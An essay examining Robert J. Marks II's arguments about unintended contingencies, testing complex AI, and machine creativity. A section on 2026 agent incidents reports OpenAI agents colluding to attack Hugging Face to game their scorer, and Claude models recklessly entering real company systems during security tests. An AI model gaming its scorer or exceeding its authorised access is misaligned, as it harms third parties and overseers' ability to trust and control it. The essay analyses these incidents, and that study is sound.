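# Robert J. Marks II on unintended contingencies and the testing of complex AI systems

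## What Marks means by an unintended contingency, and the failures he cites

Robert J. Marks II is an electrical engineer at Baylor University who writes about how artificial intelligence (AI) goes wrong. He argues that a complex system can encounter a situation its designers did not plan for, and may then do something nobody wanted. Marks calls this an unintended contingency and ranks it as the greatest threat from AI. He and two co-authors have also published a mathematical model in which the number of situations a system must handle can grow exponentially with its complexity.

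Marks made his career in neural networks, the learning programs behind most present-day AI. He edited the journal *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* from 1992 to 1997, and Brooks (2007) reported in *Baylor Professor Recognized as Pioneer in Neural Networks* that one of the field's main conferences had honoured him. In a January letter, Marks (2026) gives his current posts as Distinguished Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Baylor and director of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. He was director when the Center opened in July 2018, according to its news site, Mind Matters.

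The Walter Bradley Center belongs to the Discovery Institute in Seattle, which promotes intelligent design, the view that a designer explains some features of living things better than unguided evolution does. In *About the Center*, the Center says its mission is to explore the benefits and challenges of AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". It also partly supported the 2022 paper that sets out the model. That mission gives the Center a stake in showing that machines fall short of people, which is a good reason to check the examples but has no bearing on whether the arithmetic is right.

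### The thesis and its terms

In *The Greatest Threat We Face From AI*, a 2019 article for Mind Matters, Marks blames "the unintended contingency, the thing that never occurred to the programmer" for every failure he lists, from a silly answer on a quiz show to a near nuclear war.

*Exponential Contingency Explosion* (Haug, Marks and Dembski, 2022) treats a contingency as one combination of sensor readings and surrounding conditions that a system may meet. Its example is a washing machine with one sensor for weight and one for dirt. A heavy load in mildly dirty water is one contingency, and a light load in very dirty water is another. An unintended contingency is a case that the designers did not plan for. Marks also uses the term for the resulting behaviour, calling Watson's blunder on the quiz show "an unintended contingency of the IBM software". This double use can mislead, because designers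 may foresee a case and still handle it badly.

Marks offers three ways to reduce the danger: keep systems simple, employ programmers with domain expertise, meaning they know the field where the system will be used well, and test. For AI, he writes, low complexity means narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small set of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do, is at the high end of complexity. No one has a simple version of AGI, which is why the 2022 paper has the term in its subtitle.

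Marks does not expect fixing failures after they happen to be enough. Google's image software once labelled a picture of a black woman as a gorilla. By his account, Google's patch stopped the software from labelling anything as a gorilla, chimpanzee or monkey, even in pictures of those animals. Other unintended contingencies can turn up after any fix, and with some systems the first one does too much harm.

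### Six failures and four kinds of knowledge

Haug and colleagues begin with six failures, ranked from the curious to the very serious. The mildest comes from *Jeopardy*, the quiz show on which IBM's computer Watson beat two human champions. One clue asked for the decade in which the first modern crossword and Oreo cookies appeared. Ken Jennings answered the twenties, the host ruled him wrong, and Watson then gave the same answer. Haug and colleagues write that the programmers had not accounted for answers that another contestant had already got wrong.

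The next example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to the authors, it made a random move that threw him off his game. Another is an image classifier that was meant to recognize wolves but had learned to detect snow. Self-driving car software can also mistake a plastic bag lying on the road for a large rock, or one blowing in the wind for a deer.

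The last two failures killed someone or put lives at risk. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. On 26 September 1983 Oko, the Soviet satellite system that watched for missile launches, reported incoming American missiles. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the alarm and did not act on it. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. The authors describe no machine learning in Oko, so the case is evidence about complex warning systems, not about programs that learn from data. It still fits their analysis, which they offer for "AI, or any system".

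Marks and his co-authors sort the failures using categories from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, who distinguished known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. A known known is a contingency that the designers have identified and tested, so they know whether the system copes with it. A known unknown is one they have identified but not tested. An unknown unknown is one that even a well-informed designer did not expect. Marks and his co-authors add a fourth category, the overlooked known, which the designer missed through oversight and which looks so obvious afterwards that the designer might "facepalm in embarrassment".

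| Failure | Category in the 2022 paper | The authors' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watson repeats a wrong answer | Overlooked known | The designers missed an obvious situation |
| Deep Blue's random move | Known unknown | The designers had not considered every situation |
| Wolf classifier that learned snow | Known unknown | Nobody can test every possible image |
| Plastic bag taken for a rock or deer | Overlooked known | People who know driving expect debris on the road |
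| Uber crash | Overlooked known | A driving expert knows that cars meet pedestrians |
| Oko false alarm | "Unanticipated unknown" | The cause became evident only on investigation |

The label for Oko is not one of the four, but the authors presumably mean an unknown unknown. They call unknown unknowns the most troublesome kind, yet at most one of their six cases is one. Somebody with experience should have foreseen half of the cases. The list is therefore decent support for Marks's advice to hire people who know the field, but weaker support for the idea of a threat that nobody could foresee.

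The sorting also relies on hindsight. The authors treat a plastic bag on a road as an obvious case and sunlight on a cloud, seen by a satellite looking down at the Earth, as an unforeseeable one, but they give no test that would separate the two before the failure happens.

### The classifier that learned snow

Haug and colleagues, citing a TEDx talk, describe a deep neural network that mistook a husky for a wolf. In their account, the programmers investigated and found that all the training pictures of wolves contained snow. The story almost certainly goes back to an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who picked 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, their classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.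 They write that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", to find out whether people would notice the fault.

The participants first saw ten of the classifier's predictions, including a husky in snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. More than a third trusted the classifier, and a little under half mentioned snow as something it might be using. Trust dropped substantially after they saw explanations of the predictions. The experiment was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues admit, but it bears on Marks's worry because it shows that people can look at a system's answers and miss what it has learned. However, its designers knew exactly what they had made, so it is not an example of a contingency that never occurred to the programmer.

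The details of the wolf story also vary between sources. In his 2019 article, Marks doesn't name the misclassified animal. It is a husky in the 2022 paper and in Mind Matters' *When AI Fails, the Results Are Sometimes Amusing. Sometimes Not*, a 2021 podcast transcript, but a bear in a project description by Marks and Diaz that otherwise follows the paper almost word for word. Alongside the wolf example, the 2019 article includes a military classifier meant to find tanks that supposedly learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. Marks concedes in a footnote that people have disputed the tank story.

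### Deep Blue's two moves

According to Haug and colleagues, one of Deep Blue's moves unsettled Kasparov, and a chess expert praised it as "an incredibly refined move". Years later, they write, Murray Campbell, one of the designers, disclosed that a bug had made the computer pick the move at random. They compare the praise to hailing a child's finger painting as modern art.

The two moves came in different games. The bug occurred at the end of game one, which Deep Blue lost. Campbell told Foo (2014), in the radio piece *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the program was working on a move that would have prolonged a losing game, then switched at the last second to a very bad one. His fellow designer Feng-hsiung Hsu had already described the episode in the book *Behind Deep Blue*. Passages from the book, which a contributor copied into the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's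 defeat?*, identify the bad move as 44...Rd1, a rook move that lost immediately.

The praise came from the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan. Albert Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, connects it with game two, which Deep Blue won. Kasparov had left pawns as bait, but the computer declined them and played 36.axb5 and then 37.Be4, which shut down his counterplay. It chose Be4 through search, not by chance. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, explain that the program first preferred a queen move, found on deeper search that it gave Kasparov too much in return, and switched to Be4. They say the search took roughly 15 minutes. The computer's log, which the chess programmer Robert Hyatt posted in the same thread, shows the same switch, but its timer reads 199, presumably seconds.

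The confusion between the two moves probably began with the Wired article by Finley (2012) that the paper cites. Finley was unsure which game the move belonged to, and connected it with both Campbell's disclosure and Seirawan's praise, which was actually for a good move. Marks and his co-authors repeated the mistake.

Campbell suggested that the bug had rattled Kasparov, but told Foo that he did not know if this was true. Kasparov's aide, Mig Greengard, relayed that Kasparov called the theory ridiculous. By Kasparov's own account, it was game two that "left a scar in my memory". The designers already knew about the bug but had not yet fixed it. According to Hsu, it had troubled the team for over a month and had made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training game. Software often fails because of known faults that haven't been fixed, but this is different from failing because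 the designers never thought of the case.

### The Uber crash

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night when the Uber car hit her. According to early findings quoted in Marks's 2019 article, the car's software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake hard, but Marks adds that by then it was too late.

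His quotation ends just before an important fact, that Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Fortune (2018) reported this from the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber said it disabled the braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". It relied on the human operator to step in but had not designed the system to alert her.

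Neither the 2019 article nor the 2022 paper mentions the operator, but she is central to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The investigators concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. They also included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

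Haug and colleagues give a different cause. They write that the NTSB attributed the failure to "a fusion" of three sensor systems, and later that the car killed the pedestrian because of a clash between its radar, lidar (a laser rangefinder) and camera. The phrase "a fusion" comes from a WNYC news story, *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), which uses it to describe the equipment on the car. The NTSB does not include a clash between sensors in its probable cause or its list of contributing factors. Haug and colleagues go on to use the supposed clash as an argument against tightly connected design.

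Part of the case fits Marks's description. The paper also quotes the investigators as finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which anyone who has driven in a city would have included. But the NTSB faulted Uber for mismanaging an "anticipated safety risk". Uber expected the software, which was still in development, to fail at times, and had put a person behind the wheel for that reason. Although leaving out jaywalkers was an oversight, Uber chose to switch off automatic emergency braking and rely on one unsupervised operator as the backup.

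### What six chosen failures can support

Excluding the snow classifier, and treating the Deep Blue story as only a bug in a lost game, Marks's argument rests on Watson, the plastic bags, Uber and Oko. If the reported details are right, each involved a situation the design did not account for, and the harm depended on what the system controlled and who was watching it. Petrov doubted Oko's warning and nothing happened, while the operator of the Uber car in Tempe was looking at her phone. Human supervision decided the outcome in these two cases, the gravest Marks cites, but it is not among his three remedies.

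Marks's cases cannot establish how often such failures happen. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which the system could have failed. Marks chose his cases because something went wrong, so they provide a few failures but no count of the occasions. On the 2021 podcast, Justin Bui, a member of his research group, described a classifier he had built that told cats from dogs with 97 or 98 per cent accuracy. When he showed it a kumquat, it classified the fruit as a dog. That error reveals a gap in the program, but it does not change the accuracy on cats and dogs or indicate how often the program will be shown anything else.

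Haug and colleagues write that the failures they cite come from "systems of broad complexity", whereas narrow AI is "typically more error free". Their only example of the latter is Israel's Harpy, a missile that circles over an area and homes in on radar, which they say has worked without flaw. But most of the systems on their list of failures are also narrow by the usual definition, since Deep Blue only played chess, the wolf classifier only sorted pictures, and Oko only watched for missiles. Marks's own remark in 2019 that commercial AI had so far been relatively narrow supports the same reading. To find out whether broader systems fail more often, researchers would have to count failures and opportunities to fail for both kinds of system doing comparable work.

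## Whether surprising behaviour shows creativity or agency

When a machine does something its designers never planned, people may take it as a sign that the machine had an idea of its own or wanted something. Marks rejects both readings. His case against machine creativity appears in his book *Non-Computable You* (2022) and comes down to four claims:

1. A program does what people program or train it to do.
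2. A program that searches through a huge number of options can come up with a result that surprises its author.
3. The credit for that result belongs to whoever chose the options.
4. A surprising result is therefore no evidence that the program is creative.

The argument goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never built. She thought it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, replied in 1950 that perhaps people never create anything wholly new either. He added that machines often surprised him, so surprise might be the better thing to look for.

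*Marks: Artificial Intelligence Is No More Creative Than a Pencil* notes that Turing admitted his surprise at machines tended to come from his own errors. Turing also anticipated the objection that the creative act in such cases was his own, and Marks complains that Turing set it aside as a question about consciousness. Marks is right that surprise proves little. It depends on what the observer knew beforehand, so even a calculator can surprise someone who has not worked out the answer.

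### The Lovelace test and Marks's two examples

Marks prefers a stricter standard, the Lovelace test, which Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, devised with Paul Bello and David Ferrucci. Marks, in *Machines with Minds?*, quotes their formal version. A program A, designed by a person H, passes if and only if:

1. A produces an output o.
2. A produces o through processes it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
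3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

Marks applies the test to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. One of its moves struck experts as ingenious and unlike anything a person would play. Marks accepts that the programmers did not expect the move, but they had trained AlphaGo to play Go, a game with fixed rules, and it did what it was trained to do. If AlphaGo had also beaten every opponent at Parcheesi, a much simpler game that nobody had programmed it to play, he would count that as a pass.

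His other example comes from his own research. The US Office of Naval Research hired Marks and Ben Thompson of Penn State's Applied Research Lab to evolve swarm behaviour. In a simulated square room, predators called bullies chased and killed prey called dweebs, all following simple rules. An evolutionary search tried a very large number of rules to find those that kept the swarm alive longest, measured by when the last dweeb died.

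The winning rules produced behaviour that nobody had written into the code. One dweeb led all the bullies in circles while the others huddled in a corner. When the bullies killed it, the survivors scattered, and another dweeb soon took over the role. Marks calls this a complete surprise but denies that it passes, because he and Thompson had told the computer to find the rules that prolonged the swarm's life, and it found them. He writes that a dweeb that attacked and killed a lone bully would pass, but that this will never happen because the code gives dweebs no way to kill.

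The swarm can't meet that standard, because the program would have to do something its code rules out. People don't meet it either, since even Lee Sedol's best moves were allowed by the rules of Go.

### Two standards that come apart

Marks treats two standards as one. His formal test is whether the designer can explain the output, but in his examples he judges whether the output falls outside what the designer programmed. A coding slip that let dweebs kill bullies would produce unplanned behaviour, yet a programmer could explain it in minutes. AlphaGo's move was well within the task of playing Go, but it came from a learning process that even Bringsjord says people cannot follow.

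"Explain" is also too vague a word for a test. Marks explains AlphaGo's move by saying that its programmers trained it to play Go. That explanation would fit a blunder equally well, and the same kind of explanation works for any trained program, so no trained program could pass. If the designer must instead say why the program chose one output over the alternatives, large neural networks pass all the time, even when they mislabel a kumquat as a dog, because nobody can trace most of their outputs through millions of learned numbers.

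Bringsjord anticipated the second problem. In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?*, a partial transcript of a podcast with Marks, he expects AI developers to say that their systems are black boxes and so meet his third condition. He replies that AlphaGo still doesn't count, because Go is easy in principle. A simple algorithm could play it perfectly given enough time. This adds a requirement that is not among the three conditions. By the same reasoning, no mathematical proof would count as creative, whoever found it, because a program that listed every possible string of symbols and checked each one would eventually find any proof that exists.

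Marks and Bringsjord also disagree about what would be enough to show creativity in a machine. Marks suggested that AlphaGo would be creative if it could play checkers without additional programming. Bringsjord granted that this would be problem-solving creativity but said, "That's not genuine origination", since the two games have the same formal structure. He would want to see a novel of the right sort, after checking that nobody had stored its passages in the machine beforehand.

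### From surprise to a flash of genius

In October 2025 Marks discussed the test's weaknesses on his podcast with Georgios Mappouras, a computer engineer who has proposed his own test. Mind Matters' *The Challenge of Proving Creativity in AI*, an unsigned summary, reports two difficulties. The first is that researchers would have to check everything the model had learned from to show that an output is new. The second is that a designer who deliberately builds a creative machine should not be surprised when it works. According to the summary, both men agreed that true creativity produces new functionality, something that cannot be derived from what already existed. Taken literally, this excludes all mathematical theorems, because they follow from axioms that mathematicians already have.

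In his January 2026 letter, Marks wrote that AI "will never possess emotions, creativity, or understanding". By May he sounded more open. An OpenAI model had just made progress on Paul Erdős's question of how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In *What AI Has and Hasn’t Solved Recently in Math*, Marks (2026) called the result "jaw-dropping" and found it even more astonishing that OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics.

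This looks very much like AlphaGo winning at Parcheesi. A general-purpose model does many tasks that nobody programmed individually, and Marks himself says that research mathematics was one of them here. He could answer that the model had learned mathematics in training, because OpenAI trained it on problems and texts of every kind, but then no task in writing or reasoning would ever fall outside its training, and every general-purpose model would fail the Parcheesi standard whatever it did.

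The May article does not mention the Lovelace test. Marks now distinguishes horizontal innovation, which combines known ideas, from vertical innovation, which needs "raw creativity". He classes the OpenAI result as horizontal because the model applied harmonic analysis to a question that people had approached through discrete geometry. His examples of vertical innovation include Newton's calculus and Claude Shannon's information theory. He will concede that AI has achieved vertical innovation "when it has the equivalent of a true flash of genius", and so far he sees no evidence of one.

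Mathematicians judged the result more generously. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes one who took it as proof that AI can have "original ingenious ideas", and Noga Alon of Princeton called it a "spectacular solution" in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). Marks's new standard, a flash of genius, is also hard to apply, because it describes how an idea arrives in a person's mind and he does not say how an observer would recognise the equivalent in a machine. The standard is demanding for people too. His own example of horizontal innovation is Robert Kearns's intermittent windscreen wiper, which inspired the film *Flash of Genius* and which Kearns based on the blinking of an eyelid.

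### Who earns the credit

In his third claim, Marks credits "the computer programmer who chose the set of solutions to be explored". This is somewhat persuasive for the swarm, because he and Thompson decided which rules the search could try. It is less persuasive for Go, because DeepMind did not invent the rules that determine the legal moves.

Choosing the set of possible texts explains almost nothing about which text a system produces. A keyboard with 100 characters allows 10<sup>2000</sup> different texts of 1,000 characters. That set contains every short proof and poem, but it is mostly gibberish. Picking out one text takes more than 6,600 yes-or-no decisions, and whoever chose the set has made none of them.

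Mappouras has a better version of the argument, which he directs against Marks's concession that AI innovates horizontally. In *Horizontal Innovation Requires More Than Novel Outputs* (Mind Matters, 2026), he distinguishes output novelty, a result nobody has seen before, from algorithmic novelty, a new method for solving problems. Chess engines find moves that astonish grandmasters, but people realized that tree search would work well with pruning, which discards unpromising lines of play. He argues that people likewise designed a language model's architecture, objective and training process, and that the model searches the space they created.

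This at least identifies the right source, since training makes a model more likely to write a proof than gibberish. But Mappouras's two kinds of novelty overlap. An algorithm can be written down, so a program that produces text could output a new algorithm. His argument also credits whatever shaped the solver, but people are shaped by their teachers, and nobody credits a mathematician's theorem to the university that trained her.

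To treat machines and people differently, Marks needs a separate premise, that human minds do something no program can. He takes it largely from the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that human understanding goes beyond any algorithm. Marks also cites Turing's proof from the 1930s that no algorithm can solve certain problems. That proof shows a limit on programs, but it does not show that people can solve those problems. Without the premise about human minds, "it only did what it was trained to do" counts no more against a machine than against a person.

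### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. It has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that an unreleased version of its model Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. During the attempt, Claude unexpectedly raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

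The best reply open to Marks is that Claude did not do the work alone. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, writes that Alpöge guided the work over months and that current AI could not have managed without him. Alpöge also describes guiding the approach, but adds that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On that account the credit is shared, which is more than Marks's pencil comparison allows, since a pencil cannot outpace its user.

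He could also class the proof as horizontal innovation. Two days after its release, Marcus put its length at 250,000 pages and said it had not yet produced any general lessons about how to do mathematics. Mathematicians can study the proof to find out whether it contains a new method or an enormous combination of old ones.

Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a colleague who, within a week of the news, gave another reason to deny that AI is truly creative, namely that no AI has come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. The charge would be unfair to Marks if he made the horizontal reply, since he set out that standard six months before the proof. It is fairer as a comment on the longer record, since playing checkers or Parcheesi would once have been enough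 to count as creative.

### HAL and the meaning of agency

Marks's main example of a machine that seems to want something is HAL 9000, the ship's computer that turns on the crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In his 2019 article for Mind Matters, Marks wrote that HAL did this because its programming put the mission above the astronauts' lives, not because it had become self-aware. He repeated this explanation in a radio interview excerpted in Mind Matters' *Computer Prof* (2024), where he described the problem as "faulty AI programming" and said that AI should not be in charge of everything without human oversight.

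Other writers read HAL in much the same way. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, blame irreconcilable objectives rather than malice, and Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* attributes the problem to how people specify what they want. But these readings all give HAL an objective. In the sense that matters for safety, a system pursues a goal if it keeps steering towards the same result and changes its methods when circumstances change. This definition concerns only behaviour, so a system can meet it without being conscious. A chess program can steer towards checkmate without anyone supposing that it experiences anything.

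Marks therefore denies that HAL is conscious, but not that it pursues goals. He tends to treat separate questions as one, as when he writes of "assessing creativity (and therefore consciousness and humanness)". A machine might be creative without being conscious, or pursue a goal by unoriginal means.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, on cybersecurity exercises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass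 them anyway. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognized the attack was outside their assignment.

The agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had set up no such check, and Wijk and colleagues think a cheat that the agents found within hours would have worked. Yet the agents spent days trying to get around the check they had imagined. The real scoring rule cannot explain that effort. An explanation has to mention the result the agents were after and what they thought was in the way, which is how people ordinarily explain an action by its goal.

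Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, much like the sacrificial dweebs. However, Marks and Thompson had set their search to prolong the life of the whole swarm, whereas OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. The agents started the joint project themselves, and some recruited others to take the risks.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the episode as an extended case of reward hacking, a known problem in which a model trained by trial and error finds ways to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93 per cent were among the hardest 22 per cent. Marks could fairly say that training produced this behaviour and that nobody intended it, but a goal that comes from training is still a goal. A salesman who fakes orders to earn a bonus does so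 on purpose, even though his employer never intended it.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during security tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July, when Anthropic knew of only three of the incidents, it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote, and found that the models themselves had read the evidence in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly.

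The change of view rested partly on experiments. Researchers restarted the models partway through an incident and changed the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. Such experiments can distinguish a model that has misunderstood its situation from one that continues regardless, which neither the designers' surprise nor the Lovelace test can do.

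Parts of the assessment fit Marks's view. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. It also admits that it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits, which is an unintended contingency in Marks's sense. But the evidence is limited. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and over a thousand very long transcripts, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

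None of this shows that the models were conscious. Marcus told Brangham and Norris in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that the OpenAI incident was alarming even if the agents are not treated as people. He blamed OpenAI's weak monitoring and said that the agents do not really understand instructions such as not to steal credentials. Marks might well agree, though there are no known comments by him on these incidents or on the Riemann proof.

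Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a study of simulated cases, that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes it and acts anyway. Marks's remedies suit the first kind, because a designer who knows the field can add the missing case. His account is harder to apply to the second kind. He describes contingencies as situations that a system runs into, but the agents in July went looking for gaps their designers had left, and each gap gave them new situations to act in.

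## How the number of cases grows with complexity

In their 2022 paper, Marks, Samuel Haug and William Dembski try to count the situations a system can meet. They define complexity by the number of sensors a system has and the number of environmental conditions in which it must work. Their definition leaves out how hard the system is to design and what goes on inside it. The number of contingencies can grow exponentially because each added sensor or condition can multiply it.

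### The washing machine

The weight and dirt sensors of the authors' washing machine give only two readings each, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 contingencies. A machine either copes with a contingency (1) or fails (0), so its record over all four is a string of four digits, and there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 such strings. The authors set them side by side in what they call the design performance matrix:

| Load, water | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
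|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, mild | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Light, very dirty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy, mild | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy, very dirty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

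A machine in column 7 handles a light load in very dirty water, but a machine in column 8 does not. Only a machine in column 15 handles every load. Two quite different machines can share a column because the matrix records only their results, not how they get them.

Four washes, one for each row, are enough to show which column a machine belongs to, even though there are sixteen possible patterns. If judges mark each wash from 1 to 10, the number of patterns rises to 10,000, but four washes are still enough.

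### From two sensors to twenty

In conjunctive design, sensor readings act in combination and every combination is a separate case. If there are |A| sensors with s levels each, they have s<sup>|A|</sup> combinations. Environmental conditions, such as the room temperature or the type of detergent, multiply the count in the same way. With |E| conditions of t levels each, the formulas are:

- contingencies = s<sup>|A|</sup> × t<sup>|E|</sup>
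- pass-or-fail patterns = 2<sup>contingencies</sup>

Twenty two-level sensors, with no environmental conditions, give 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 contingencies and about 6.7 × 10<sup>315,652</sup> patterns. Although Haug and colleagues emphasize the number of patterns, only about a million tests are needed, because each test rules out half of the patterns that remain. Simulating a million washes is a modest job for a computer.

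A condition that the designers discover late multiplies the number of contingencies by t, the number of states the condition can take. If the machine turns out to behave differently in cold, medium and hot rooms, its 4 contingencies become 12.

The count also depends on how finely the designers divide the readings. If they record ten levels from each of the 20 sensors, they get 10<sup>20</sup> contingencies for the same machine. The model has no rule for choosing the number of levels, so part of any large count comes from how the system is described.

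### Loosely connected design

As a design remedy, the paper proposes disjunctive design, in which each sensor's effect can be assessed separately. The sensor cases are then added rather than multiplied, so the sensors contribute s × |A| cases. In the paper's example, a car that needs to turn right can turn the steering wheel, brake lightly on the right-hand tyres or speed up the left-hand ones. A conjunctive rule joins these actions with AND and requires all of them, while a disjunctive rule joins them with OR and requires only one.

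| Two-level sensors | Two-level conditions | Conjunctive cases | Disjunctive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 20 | 0 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 20 | 10 | 1,073,741,824 | 40,960 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,099,511,627,776 | 41,943,040 |

With 20 sensors and 10 conditions, disjunctive design cuts the count by a factor of about 26,000. The reduction applies only to the sensors. Haug and colleagues accept that designers cannot separate environmental conditions in advance in this way, so the full disjunctive formula is s|A| × t<sup>|E|</sup>. Ten more conditions multiply the count by 1,024 with or without disjunctive design. Haug and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that contingencies grow linearly with complexity in loosely connected systems. Their definition of complexity includes the conditions, so this is true only when designers add sensors and keep the number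 of conditions fixed.

The authors admit that, even with fewer cases to test, someone must still examine how the separately tested parts perform together. Designers also cannot always connect the parts loosely. A car that detects something on radar may need its camera to tell whether it is a person or a plastic bag, so the system has to combine the two readings.

### How many pictures there are

Haug and colleagues treat every pixel of a picture as a sensor, so even a simple image classifier has far more cases than any washing machine. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, they multiply 256 levels of brightness by 3 colours to get 768 values per pixel, and therefore 768<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>28,854</sup>, possible pictures.

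This is a mistake. In standard 24-bit colour, each pixel combines one of 256 levels of red with one of 256 levels of green and one of 256 levels of blue. That makes 256<sup>3</sup> = 16,777,216 values per pixel and about 10<sup>72,247</sup> pictures. Adding the levels of the three colours is what the paper's disjunctive formula does, although the colours in a pixel act in combination. The error makes no practical difference, because nobody could test either number of pictures.

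The authors call their figure "overstated", since most of these pictures are random noise that a classifier is unlikely to be given. They suggest counting only the pictures that fit into a PNG file below some size. But even a two-kilobyte limit would admit all of the roughly 10<sup>3,010</sup> pictures made only of pure black and pure white pixels, and nearly all of those are noise too. To narrow the count to pictures that matter, designers need domain expertise about what people will point the camera at.

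### When one rule covers every case

A 64-bit adder is a circuit that adds two 64-digit binary numbers. It has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and trying them all at a billion additions a second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Engineers can still prove that the circuit is correct because one rule covers every pair: at each position, add the two digits and any carry from the previous position.

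In *PolyAdd*, Drechsler (2020) proved that for three types of adder circuit, the work of a complete check grows only polynomially with the number of digits, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially. The method turns each output of the circuit into a decision diagram, a network of yes-or-no questions about the input digits. By his formula, the diagram for the top digit of a 64-bit sum needs at most 196 nodes, although that digit depends on all 128 input digits.

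The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had made the general point half a century earlier, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). He considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> products would have taken more than 10,000 years, so he proposed reasoning from the multiplier's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. Haug and colleagues leave internal structure out of their model, so they calculate how much work it takes to check a system purely from the outside, one case at a time.

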